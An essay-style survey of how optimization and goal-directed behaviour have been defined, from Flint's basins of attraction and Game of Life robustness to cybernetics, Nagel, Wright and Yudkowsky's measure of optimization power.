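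Krakovna and Kumar call any state of the infinite grid a pattern. One pattern, with finitely many live cells, represents the agent, and another, called the context, represents its environment. They combine the two using a mask, which marks the cells the agent will occupy. By default, these are the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide. The marked cells take their values from the agent, and all the others take theirs from the context.

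Let p be the agent, c a context and c(p) the combined pattern. The agent is robust for a set of target states P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the game starting from c(p) reaches a state in P at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Flint's basin contains states of the whole system, including damaged ones, but here the agent always starts intact and only its surroundings vary.

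Krakovna and Kumar build disturbances into the starting state rather than changing the grid during the game. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a context with a glider 25 cells away can represent a collision that happens about 100 steps later. This has the advantage that every disturbance obeys the game's own rules. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledge that one could also define robustness against changes made from outside during the game.

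The choice affects which kinds of recovery the definition can test directly. A block is a square of four live cells. If someone deletes one of them, the other three survive because each still has two live neighbours, and the missing cell comes back because it has three. The mask always places an intact block, so no context can start with a damaged one. Something else on the grid would have to remove a cell later.

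Krakovna and Kumar first listed the empty board as an optimizing system because it becomes empty again after small additions. If someone adds one or two live cells, each has at most one live neighbour and dies at the next step, and no dead cell has the three live neighbours it needs to come alive.

They withdrew the example when they realized that the same reasoning would make every finite pattern an optimizing system, which Krakovna and Kumar considered uninteresting. Every finite pattern has empty space around it, and two stray cells far enough away vanish there just as quickly without affecting the pattern. The solver's output registers have the same problem, because a program can erase a change that would never have affected its calculation, whether or not it is solving an optimization problem.

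One reader was willing to count every finite pattern. The reader argued that if two planets in a distant star system are about to collide, the universe is an optimizing system for that collision, whatever people do on Earth. The reader proposed treating parts that don't affect each other as separate systems. For the solver, that would mean testing only changes that can affect the calculation, which excludes changes to the unused contents of its registers.

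### Many problems and many disturbances

The Game of Life can imitate any computer, so one could in principle build Wentworth's solver on the grid and let the context supply the problem. Suppose the context contains the numbers p and q in the objective x² + xy + y² − px − qy, which is lowest at x = (2p − q)/3, y = (2q − p)/3. If p and q can each be any whole number from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 contexts, and the solver gives the right answer in all of them.

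Whether the solver is robust depends on how we describe the target. If the target is for the output cells to hold (2, 1), the solver fails in every context except p = 5, q = 4. If the target is for them to hold the lowest point of whatever objective the input cells contain, the solver is robust across all 10,000 contexts. To meet this second target, the grid has to keep the original p and q so that the answer can be compared with the problem.

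With the second target, a one-shot solver can be highly robust without recovering from any disturbance during its run. But the same is true of an adding program whose target is that the output cells hold the sum of the inputs. This kind of robustness is close to what programmers call correctness. Krakovna and Kumar say that a system seems more like an optimizing system if it succeeds in more contexts and has a more restrictive target, but they leave open how to measure either.

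Solving different problems and recovering from a disturbance are also separate abilities. If p changes from 5 to 8 before the run, the right answer moves to (4, 0), and the solver has to find the new answer. A disturbance during the run normally leaves the right answer unchanged, and the program has to undo the damage to reach it. With p = 5 and q = 4, elimination reduces the problem to 1.5y = 1.5. If a glider then hits the working memory and changes the right-hand side to 3, the solver writes (1.5, 2) instead of (2, 1) and halts without correcting the error.

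Krakovna and Kumar's definition can cover both abilities, because C may include contexts with gliders as well as contexts with different problems. If a glider damages only working memory, a solver that runs in a loop will still write the right answer on its next run, but the one-shot solver will not. However, the definition only requires the game to reach a target state at some step, so the one-shot solver still succeeds if a glider destroys the answer after the solver has written (2, 1). They also mention a stricter alternative, in which the system must reach the target and stay there. The late glider would make the solver fail under that version.

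## Does the definition admit too much or too little?

The solver's output registers meet Flint's definition too easily, and so do many physical objects that nobody would call optimizers. If these objects really correct errors, error correction is not sufficient for optimization. But some of them qualify only because of how someone chose to describe them.

### Metal bars, leaves and gases

One reader of *The ground of optimization* asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer. If one end is hotter than the other, heat flows along the bar until its temperature is uniform. The target set contains the states of uniform temperature, and the basin contains every temperature pattern that doesn't vaporize the metal.

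Suppose one half of the bar is at 80°C, the other half is at 20°C, and no heat escapes. Both halves end up at 50°C. If someone warms one half by 20 degrees partway through, both end up at 60°C instead. The bar has recovered if the target is any uniform temperature, but not if the target is 50°C. Putting the bar in a large room at 20°C removes the ambiguity, because the bar then returns to 20°C whether someone heats or cools it.

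The reader added that the bar is in one respect more robust than an AI system. Cutting out a small piece of metal doesn't stop the rest from conducting heat, while removing a tiny part of a computer can disable it. Flint grades optimization by robustness, so he cannot easily dismiss the bar as a very weak case.

A dead leaf raises the same difficulty. It rots whether it lands flat or curled, and tearing it in half won't prevent this.

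Flint discusses the largest case of this type, the whole universe. According to the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system tends toward maximum disorder. Flint argues that the universe still doesn't qualify, or qualifies only as an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. One commenter concluded instead that a process that brings nearly everything into its target set must be a strong optimizer.

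The relative size of the target set depends on what one counts as a state. If a million gas molecules start in the left half of a box, they spread out until the number on the left is almost always between 498,000 and 502,000. About 99.99% of the ways to assign a million molecules to the two halves meet this condition, so the target set is nearly as large as the set of all possibilities, and the gas barely optimizes. But if one records only the number on the left, there are 1,000,001 possible states and the target set contains 4,001 of them, or 0.4%, so the gas optimizes strongly.

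### The bottle cap

The best-known example of something a definition wrongly admits is the bottle cap in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, by the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan. Filan criticizes definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal fares better than it would if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets such a definition because it keeps in water that could otherwise get out, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

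Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle is not an optimizing system. First, he takes the basin and the target set to be the same, the arrangements with all the water inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, a molecule that somehow gets out has no tendency to return. He thinks the second reason restates the first. If escaped molecules did return, the basin would include arrangements with some water outside.

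A commenter replied that Flint didn't have to choose such a small basin. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room and has a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The molecules in the room fly about until they hit the cap, and eventually they are all in the bottle. This bottle meets the definition if the basin includes arrangements with water in the room, but it fails with Flint's original basin, even though its behavior is the same. A bottle with an ordinary cap fails with either basin.

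Flint can avoid this problem by using the standard meaning of a basin, which is every state from which the system ends up in the target set. Fixing the target then fixes the basin. The ordinary bottle's basin is no larger than its target set, but the one-way bottle's is larger, so the one-way bottle qualifies, as the metal bar does.

A one-way cap could not work unaided. It is a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that sorts gas molecules by opening a door only to those coming from one side. Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains that the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so one could in principle work out a closed system's past from its present state. A molecule now in the bottle may have started there or come in through the cap, so the system's present state must differ between the two cases. With the demon, the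 difference is the record in its memory. A real device would more likely give off heat. A chilled bottle, for example, collects water vapour by condensation while its refrigerator warms the air elsewhere.

Filan later found that the definitions he had criticized as too broad also exclude some optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment from moral philosophy to construct such cases. Suppose one robot is tidying a room and a second robot will take over if the first is missing or broken. The room would end up just as tidy without the first robot, so a definition that compares outcomes with and without it doesn't classify it as an optimizer. Flint's definition avoids this mistake because it applies to the whole room, which becomes tidy again after a disturbance whichever robot does the work.

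### What counts as a small target set?

Even after the basin is fixed, its size relative to the target set depends on how the system is described. The reader who noticed that giving a variable more bits enlarges a program's basin also pointed out that one can add dummy variables to any system that return to zero after every step.

A counter that runs from 0 to 7 and starts again has no tendency toward any smaller set of its eight states. If the description also includes ten dummy bits that the program resets to zero after each step, there are 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible starting states, but only eight are possible one step later. The counter then seems to have a basin 1,024 times as large as its target set, and each further dummy bit doubles the ratio. It also corrects errors, because any dummy bit that is changed goes back to zero. Krakovna and Kumar met the same problem in the Game of Life,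 where the empty board could have made every finite pattern count as an optimizing system.

Flint could object that his configurations are arrangements of atoms, so nobody can invent variables at will, but someone still has to decide which atoms belong to the system. Including a drying puddle in the system would have much the same effect as adding dummy bits.

Continuous quantities cause a further problem, because the basin and the target set may both contain infinitely many states. To call one of them small, we need a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of states. Suppose a machine takes a clay cube of any width up to 10 centimetres and adds or removes clay until the cube is between 1 and 2 centimetres wide. The target set is a tenth of the range by width but 0.7% by volume, since it runs from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres out of a possible 1,000.

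Physics supplies a natural measure, the volume a set of states occupies in the space of all possible positions and momenta. Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed, but a closed system preserves this volume as it changes, so a basin cannot shrink into a smaller target set. No closed system therefore meets the definition on this measure, which is the least arbitrary one available.

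The marble only appears to be an exception. It comes to rest in the same place wherever someone releases it, but the whole system doesn't converge, because friction warms the bowl and the air, and the exact motions of their molecules still depend on where the marble started.

Daniel C concludes that only part of a closed system can converge, and identifies three ways an agent can make this happen. The agent can release heat into the surroundings, measure the part it is changing and store the results in its memory, as the demon does, or use information it already has. For example, if a notebook correctly lists which of a hundred coins show heads, someone can follow the list to turn every coin to heads, and the notebook will still record how the coins lay before.

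Flint's tree example has the same difficulty. He says the tree's target set is tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms, but his definition compares the target set with the basin, which contains only arrangements that include a viable tree. One commenter asked about a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed chamber. Growth increases the total disorder in the chamber, so the system is moving into a larger set when all microscopic arrangements are counted.

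To include trees and mushrooms, the definition has to describe the target by a few features, such as height and shape, though someone still has to choose them. It also has to let the surroundings absorb the heat. Flint's suggestion of an outside power source already makes the system partly open.

The commenter who raised dummy variables suggested using the simplest adequate description of each system, which would remove the ten extra bits from the counter. Two people might still disagree about which description is simplest. The commenter hoped for a guarantee that their measurements would differ by at most a constant factor, but doubted that such a guarantee exists.

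Kolmogorov complexity was the model for this hope. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols, and changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Daniel C uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the disorder of an individual state, so the result doesn't depend on what an observer knows. If all the molecules of a gas are in one place, a short program can print their positions, because the coordinates repeat. But someone must first divide the continuous range of states into cells and give each cell a code.

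Preferring simple descriptions also wouldn't exclude the metal bar. "The same temperature throughout" is about as simple as a target can be.

### Degrees, time limits and dull attractors

Flint usually responds to awkward cases by saying that optimization comes in degrees. In a discussion of a rock in a box, he suggested measuring the degree by the size of the target set relative to the basin, which gives the rock a score of zero. An ordinary capped bottle also scores zero. The gas has no definite score, because the result depends on whether one counts individual molecules or only totals.

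*Defining optimization* gives another reason for Flint's idea of judging a system only up to a finite time. It discusses ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over all the states available to them, and concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. A limit of a hundred years would let the tree qualify even though its sealed chamber will eventually decay, and would exclude the universe's approach to maximum disorder. But a time limit favours quick processes over interesting ones, since a short copper bar reaches an even temperature in minutes while a team of builders may need months to finish a house.

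Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, instead accepts simple attractors, such as a marble in a bowl, as optimizers, but dull ones. It reasons that people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and the marble is none of these. This view is consistent, but it makes the interesting distinction the one between agents and other optimizers.

In a review of Flint's essay, Kosoy explains why the distinction between optimization and agency matters for AI risk. If optimization alone defined the category of danger, that category would also include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for higher temperatures. These problems need very different solutions. Kosoy proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, since an agent can steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which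 one it is in. A metal bar that reliably returns to room temperature cannot do this.

### A program that halts when disturbed

Other critics complained that the definition is too narrow. Hill climbing is a method that keeps moving to a better neighbouring choice until it can find none. One commenter imagined a program that runs thousands of identical copies of a hill-climbing method and halts as soon as any copy differs from the others. Left alone, the program reaches the top of its hill as surely as a single copy would, but almost any interference makes it halt before it gets there.

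Suppose each copy solves the farmer's fencing problem by repeatedly replacing its width w with w/2 + 5, and all of them have reached 8.5. If someone changes one copy to 4, the program halts without an answer. If someone changes every copy to 4, they all go on to 7, then 8.5, and eventually 10. The program therefore recovers from one unusual kind of disturbance. Flint requires recovery from only some kinds, so the program may just qualify. But it is far less robust than an unguarded program that performs the same steps and prints the same answer.

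Engineers sometimes build such checks into safety-critical computers, because stopping can be safer than acting on a corrupted number. The commenter worried that people who relied on Flint's definition to find dangerous optimizers inside AI systems might overlook one that shut down when disturbed.

Replacing the target set with an ordering of states helps here only if the definition also drops the requirement of recovery. Every undisturbed step increases the area of the enclosure, so the program moves up an ordering by area. But if the definition also requires the program to resume moving up after someone tampers with one copy, the program still doesn't qualify.

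### Keeping things as they are

Another commenter described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible. Once something disturbs the pieces, the AI has no further goal. The basin and the target set both consist of the states in which the pieces are in position, so the definition excludes this AI for the same reason it excludes a rock on a beach, though it would include an AI that put fallen pieces back.

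The commenter thought that a utility function, which gives every state a score, would improve the definition. The obvious one gives 1 to states with the pieces in position and 0 to all others, but the AI only keeps the score at 1 and never raises it, so this function doesn't distinguish it from an intact rock. One could instead score whole histories by how long the pieces stay in position, but a chess set in an empty, locked room would also score well. Crediting the AI would require comparing the result with what would have happened without it, and the same comparison made the bottle cap count as an optimizer.

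A fuller description of the state works better, such as one that includes a dog running toward the table. When the AI shuts the door, it moves the system from a state where the pieces are in danger to one where they are safe. The safe states are only some of the states from which the AI can keep the pieces in position, so the target set is now smaller than the basin. The AI does respond to disturbances, but before they reach the board.

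### Goals without a final target

Some goals have no finished state. A commenter gave the example of travelling as fast as possible, since a traveller at any speed would still try to go faster. Flint's essay gives the similar case of a person trying to make money. He takes the target set to be the states in which the person's bank balance is high, and remarks that there is no upper bound.

Any threshold, such as £1 million or 1,000 metres per second, would be arbitrary. An ordering of the states avoids that choice. It also answers the same commenter's complaint that Flint never defines what it means to move "toward" a target set. Unless the system must actually reach the set, one needs some way to tell which states are closer to it. The commenter argued that if this means ranking all the states, the target set adds nothing.

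An ordering changes what error correction means. Suppose a rocket gains 10 metres per second of speed every second, and after a minute it is travelling at 600 metres per second. If something then slows it by 200 metres per second, it needs 20 seconds to get back to 600. It keeps accelerating after that, but it always remains 200 metres per second slower than it would have been without the disturbance. Recovery therefore has to mean resuming the climb in speed, since the rocket never catches up.

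Orderings also make it easier to admit too much, as Flint feared. He noted that a rock in a box is always in the best possible state if every state has the same score, and that any closed system seems to optimize if the score is its disorder. The measure of tightness he wanted would have to give the rock a degree of zero and account for how flat the ordering by disorder is, since nearly all configurations have almost the same disorder. He couldn't base it on the size or sharpness of a peak, because the goal of going ever faster has no peak. A stone falling in a vacuum is a simple example of the problem. It speeds up, and does so again after something slows it, so it moves up the same ordering as the rocket.

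### Which objections concern error correction itself?

The one-way bottle is a problem only for a definition that lets someone choose the basin by hand. The gas and the dummy bits are problems for any definition that compares the sizes of sets, whether or not it mentions disturbances. To handle the AI guarding the chess set, the definition has to describe the AI's surroundings more fully, and to handle the rocket, it has to use an ordering instead of a target set. It can still require error correction after either change.

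The metal bar is a harder case. On any sensible description, a bar in a room at a steady temperature returns to that temperature after being heated or cooled, so rewording the definition won't exclude it. Dovetail can keep error correction as a sufficient condition by calling such things dull optimizers, though this departs somewhat from ordinary usage. Anyone who insists that the bar isn't optimizing has to add another condition.

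Like the one-shot solver, the guarded hill-climbing program is evidence that error correction isn't necessary for optimization. Its safety check removes nearly all of its ability to recover without affecting its ability to find the top of the hill. Flint can't dismiss the program as a rare noniterative method, because it refines a current estimate just as his square-root program does.

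## How did earlier debates about goal-directed behaviour answer the same question?

The marble and metal bar examples belong to a much older debate. From the 1940s, scientists and philosophers tried to explain what a homing torpedo has in common with a hunting animal without assuming that the torpedo has a mind. Many of them proposed that both tend to reach an outcome from various starting points and despite disturbances, which is nearly the same as Flint's definition. Critics objected that pendulums and marbles in bowls also fit this description without having goals, and that some goal-directed behaviour never reaches its goal.

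### Purpose with and without feedback

The debate intensified after Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a goal. The essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

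The classification proceeds by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Otherwise it is passive, like the flight of a thrown object.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological (from the Greek *telos*, an end) if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on.
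- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it anticipates where the goal will be. A cat runs toward the place a mouse is heading for, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the remaining error. They classify a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is so fast that nerve signals from the eye probably have no time to correct it.

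In these terms, Flint's definition describes something close to teleological behaviour. Wentworth's solver resembles the snake because it takes in the problem once and then acts without checking the result. The resemblance is only partial, since the snake has to reach a frog and the solver only has to print an answer.

The essay is not quite consistent about this. Shortly before introducing the snake, it states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. This may mean that the snake has to see the frog before it strikes, but a signal that arrives before the strike cannot correct it. The essay also classes throwing a stone at a moving target as predictive, and therefore as feedback behaviour, although the thrower cannot correct the stone's path after releasing it.

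Later readers sometimes missed the distinction between "purposeful" and "teleological" behaviour. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* treats the two terms as synonyms and summarizes the 1943 essay as concluding that negative feedback controls all such behaviour, which would mean that the snake's strike has no purpose.

### Three formal conditions

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directed behaviour using a relation he called directive correlation, which depends on what would have happened as well as what did. Suppose a gunner sees an aircraft, predicts its position and fires. The aircraft's course when the gunner first sees it affects both its later position and the direction of the shot. Possible courses c₁, c₂ and c₃ would lead to positions e₁, e₂ and e₃, and to shots r₁, r₂ and r₃, respectively. The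 shot and the position are directively correlated with respect to a hit if each shot would hit an aircraft in the matching position and miss one in any of the others.

Directive correlation doesn't require correcting the shot after firing it. The snake's strike also qualifies, because the frog's position determines where the snake aims. Wentworth's solver arguably qualifies too, because the numbers it receives determine both the objective function and the answer, and an answer that is right for one objective is normally wrong for another.

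In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite started from the circumstances in which behaviour reaches its goal. The initial state of an animal or machine, together with the set of circumstances it meets (its "field conditions"), determines a chain of events. The variancy is the collection of all sets of field conditions for which the chain from a given initial state reaches the goal. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour.

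Braithwaite's variancy, the set of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal, is almost the same as the basin of attraction that Krakovna and Kumar defined for the Game of Life, where the agent's pattern stays fixed and its context varies. A single act can be plastic in Braithwaite's sense without being corrected along the way. A snake that can hit a frog in any of fifty positions has a variancy with at least fifty members, even if it can't adjust a strike after starting it.

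Ernest Nagel's condition, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), is the closest to Flint's. Nagel, a philosopher of science, considers a system whose parts can be in different states, and a property G that the system has for some combinations of those states. When the system has G, a primary variation is a change in one part that would end G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directively organised with respect to G if, for every primary variation within some range, the other parts change in ways that maintain or restore G.

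One of Nagel's examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles release less. In Flint's vocabulary, the states in which the blood is about 90% water are the target set, and the range of variations the body can correct for gives the size of the basin. Nagel also anticipated Flint by treating a system as more directively organised when that range is wider.

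In later work, Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two properties, plasticity and persistence. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) defines a system as plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and as persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Plasticity corresponds to Flint's basin, and persistence to his clause about perturbations.

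Nagel insisted that goal-directed behaviour must be persistent. Some biologists held instead that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it, as DNA helps to control an organism's development. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts Nagel's counterexample of the knee-jerk reflex, which the nervous system controls but which lacks persistence. A snake's strike, taken on its own, also lacks persistence, so Nagel would have to deny that it is goal-directed, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had called it purposeful.

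### Can independent variables exclude the pendulum?

The philosopher Richard Taylor's 1950 reply to the 1943 essay, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, includes the example of a pendulum that returns to its lowest point in ever smaller swings after a gust of wind disturbs it. The 1943 classification seems to rule out the pendulum as purposeful, since the gust supplies the energy and the pendulum's behaviour is therefore passive. But Rosenblueth and Wiener's own response to Taylor treats a magnetic compass as purposeful, and a compass needle is no more active than a pendulum.

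Nagel accepted that he had to exclude such things, because he thought the term "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it covered nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. He therefore required that the variables controlling the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

Nagel illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread apart when a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the two variables are independent and only the way the machine is built links them. He thought a ball in a bowl was different because the laws of motion connect the force that displaces the ball with the force that returns it.

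Nagel judged independence relative to the laws known at the time. According to Suppes, Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. Oddly, it means that a system could stop being goal-directed when someone discovered a new law, even if nothing in the system had changed. Nagel had pointed out in 1961 that people once regarded falling bodies as goal-directed because they thought each body sought its natural place. They reclassified them when physics improved.

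In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau finds a more serious problem with the requirement. He tries six ways to make it precise and finds that each either includes things that have no goals or excludes things that do.

| Requirement | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
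| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | Admits a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Excludes most real goal-directed systems, because they match each disturbance with a correction |
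| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent except where the system itself links them | Admits a marble in a bowl, because the link disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
| The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | Admits a pendulum with enough extra machinery attached |

Nagel himself settled on the fifth version, and Bedau's counterexample to it is convincing. The bowl's shape results from how someone made it, just as the governor's connection to the engine does. Without the bowl, gravity would not bring the marble back to the same place.

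Another option is to require negative feedback. This requirement excludes the marble if feedback needs a sensor that measures the error, as a thermostat measures temperature. But if any influence of the error on later behaviour counts as feedback, the marble has feedback, because its distance from the bottom affects the force that pulls it back.

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal because its movements have no value, rather than because it is too simple. He imagines a creature that balances using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object moves exactly as an ordinary marble would, but it belongs to a goal-directed system because its movements are good for the creature. Similarly, a marble in a bowl serves a person's goal when that person uses it to test whether a table is steady. On this view, no description of how a system moves can settle whether it has a goal.

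If Bedau is right, error correction is not sufficient for goal-directedness. His argument has no bearing on whether it is necessary. His remedy is also hard to apply to optimization, because the program that finds √2 minimizes (x² − 2)² even if nobody benefits from the answer.

### Goals that are never reached

Behavioural definitions identify a goal by the outcome that a system reaches or returns to, so they don't easily cover behaviour that fails to reach its goal. Taylor raised this problem in another 1950 article, pointing to goals that don't exist. For example, someone may search every drawer in the house for a passport that burned in a fire last year. The search has a goal, but it can't succeed. This case is especially difficult for the feedback definition, because a passport that no longer exists cannot send signals.

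The 1943 essay describes how a machine that chases a moving light can fail. The machine may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further in the other direction until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely when lifting a glass of water to the mouth. The patient is still trying to drink, although the movements lead away from the goal.

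Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. The cat's crouching doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. The natural solution is to say that if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared, then its goal is to catch a mouse.

This repair gives the cat too many goals, because the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. The repair can also miss the cat's actual goal. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the owner would have offered the cat salmon at the same moment. The cat would have taken the salmon and ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for a mouse.

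Tugby objects to adding that the cat would have caught the mouse if there had been no obstacles, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. Tugby also argues that defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the catch makes the statement trivial, since it then means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have ruled out every fix of this kind, but thinks the difficulties are a reason to consider goal-directedness a real property that patterns of behaviour cannot fully explain.

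Some philosophers instead appeal to a representation of the goal inside the system. In 1979 Frederick Adams suggested that a thermostat's dial position represents its target temperature. On this view, the thermostat has a definite goal even if the room never gets warm enough, and the searcher's idea of the passport can guide the search even after the passport is gone. Tugby doubts that such simple machines literally represent anything.

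Flint's definition covers what would happen from every starting state in the basin, not just the actual one, so it can handle a square-root program that someone switches off before it finishes. A missing goal is harder for the definition to handle. The function eˣ approaches zero as x decreases but has no minimum. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes an estimate from 0 to −1, −1.37, −1.62 and onward without end. It never converges, yet it follows the same procedure that finds the minimum of other functions. Ordering states by the value of eˣ would still describe the direction in which the estimate moves.

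### Behaviour explained by its effects

Larry Wright, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), defined goal-directed behaviour by why it occurs. On his account, a creature or machine does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble fails the second condition. It rolls downhill because of gravity and the slope, and rolling's tendency to take it to the bottom doesn't help explain why it rolls. The snake's strike passes, even though the snake cannot correct it, since snakes strike as they do because such strikes tend to catch prey. Error correction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient on Wright's account.

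Wright's account also fits Wentworth's solver. The programmer made it set the slopes to zero because doing so tends to produce the lowest point of a convex function. A program that adds 2 and 2 also has a goal, but that goal is a correct sum. Wright's test can therefore distinguish the two programs by their goals, whereas their ability to recover is the same once each runs in an endless loop.

Wright can explain some failures as well. People search drawers for lost passports because such searches tend to work, even if a particular one is hopeless. It is less clear how he can explain an alchemist trying to turn lead into gold by heating it with sulphur, because that method has no tendency to work.

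Nagel criticized Wright for modelling biological functions on conscious choice, because natural selection involves no conscious agent. The criticism of the analogy is fair, but the two conditions for goal-directed behaviour don't require a conscious agent. It is enough that snakes with inaccurate strikes caught less food and left fewer descendants.

A greater difficulty is that Wright's test usually depends on a system's history. Tugby explains that defenders of the behavioural view regard goal-directedness as a property a system has here and now, so even a machine assembled by accident could have it. They also deny that a designer's intentions settle the matter. Rosenblueth and Wiener described a weapon that, contrary to its designer's wishes, is organised to kill innocent people. People it persistently pursues need to know where it is heading more than why someone built it. Flint's emphasis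 on prediction favours the behavioural view here.

### Fields and attractors

The behavioural view still has defenders. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter from the biologist Daniel McShea's research group, follows Nagel in looking for what all goal-directed things have in common. It presents field theory, which holds that a larger surrounding structure, called a field, directs a goal-directed thing. For example, the polarized light of the sky directs a dung beetle, and the light needs no intentions to do so. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound of the target ship.

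Fields are meant to explain both plasticity and persistence. The torpedo can find the ship from anywhere the ship's sound reaches, and if something knocks it off course, the sound can still guide it back. A snake's strike has this guidance only until it begins. McShea also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so a marble in a bowl can count as a slight case, although Nagel rejected this approach.

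In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) comes even closer to Flint by defining a goal as an attractor. A system automatically compensates for perturbations that leave it in the same basin of attraction. Heylighen uses this to explain plasticity, persistence and negative feedback. He also argues that such attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, which could explain the origin of the first goal-directed systems.

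Heylighen requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, a condition that Flint's definition lacks. This means roughly that the attractor lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system. A living body meets this condition, but a marble at rest and a metal bar at room temperature do not, so it excludes the standard counterexamples more cleanly than Nagel's requirement of independent variables did.

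It still seems to count a whirlpool in a draining bath as goal-directed, since the whirlpool needs a constant flow of water and can form again after someone stirs it. Bedau uses the same whirlpool as an example of something with no interests of its own. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, though temporary ones, and connect them to how an organism maintains itself. This gives a reason to deny that the whirlpool has goals, but the same reason would also apply to a homing torpedo, which doesn't maintain itself either.

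## How do rival definitions classify the same cases?

Philosophers have identified goals by how a system moves, why its behaviour occurs, or what it represents internally. AI risk researchers are similarly divided over how to identify optimization. Some judge a system by its result, some by whether its state improves over time, and others by the algorithm it runs.

### How good is the result?

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better and finds the fraction, p, that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. If all outcomes are equally likely, p is the probability of doing at least as well by chance. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits, and each further bit halves p.

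Suppose the farmer with 40 metres of fencing considers the 2,001 widths from 0 to 20 metres in whole centimetres. A width of 9 metres encloses 99 square metres. The 201 widths from 9 to 11 metres do at least as well, so it scores log₂(2,001/201), or 3.3 bits. The best width, 10 metres, scores 11.0 bits.

The method doesn't affect the score. If gradient descent, the formula and a printed lookup table all give 10 metres, they all score 11.0 bits. A lucky guess of 10 metres scores the same, but averaging over many attempts can correct for luck. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does this by scoring an action by its expected result. Random guesses at the width average about 1.4 bits.

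Several readers thought the measure should account for effort. One compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many hills, which seems harder but can earn the same score. Yudkowsky replied that effort was a separate matter, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. On the fencing problem, random guessing takes roughly 2,000 tries to match a score of 11 bits, while gradient descent starting from 4 metres gets within half a centimetre of the answer in 11 steps.

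The score also depends on how finely one divides the choices. Measured in whole millimetres, the fence has 20,001 possible widths, and the same choice scores 14.3 bits. Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, considers this a practical obstacle to using the measure on continuous problems. Gradient descent can examine one small region very finely and miss a much better region elsewhere. A coarser search that finds the better region is clearly more powerful, but Manheim doesn't know how to express this in bits.

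Yudkowsky calls a high-scoring system an optimizer only if assuming that it has an aim improves predictions and no better explanation is available. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to assume that it aims to. He expects talk of optimization to be most useful when people can still predict a narrow final outcome after disturbing a system so much that they can't predict its intermediate steps.

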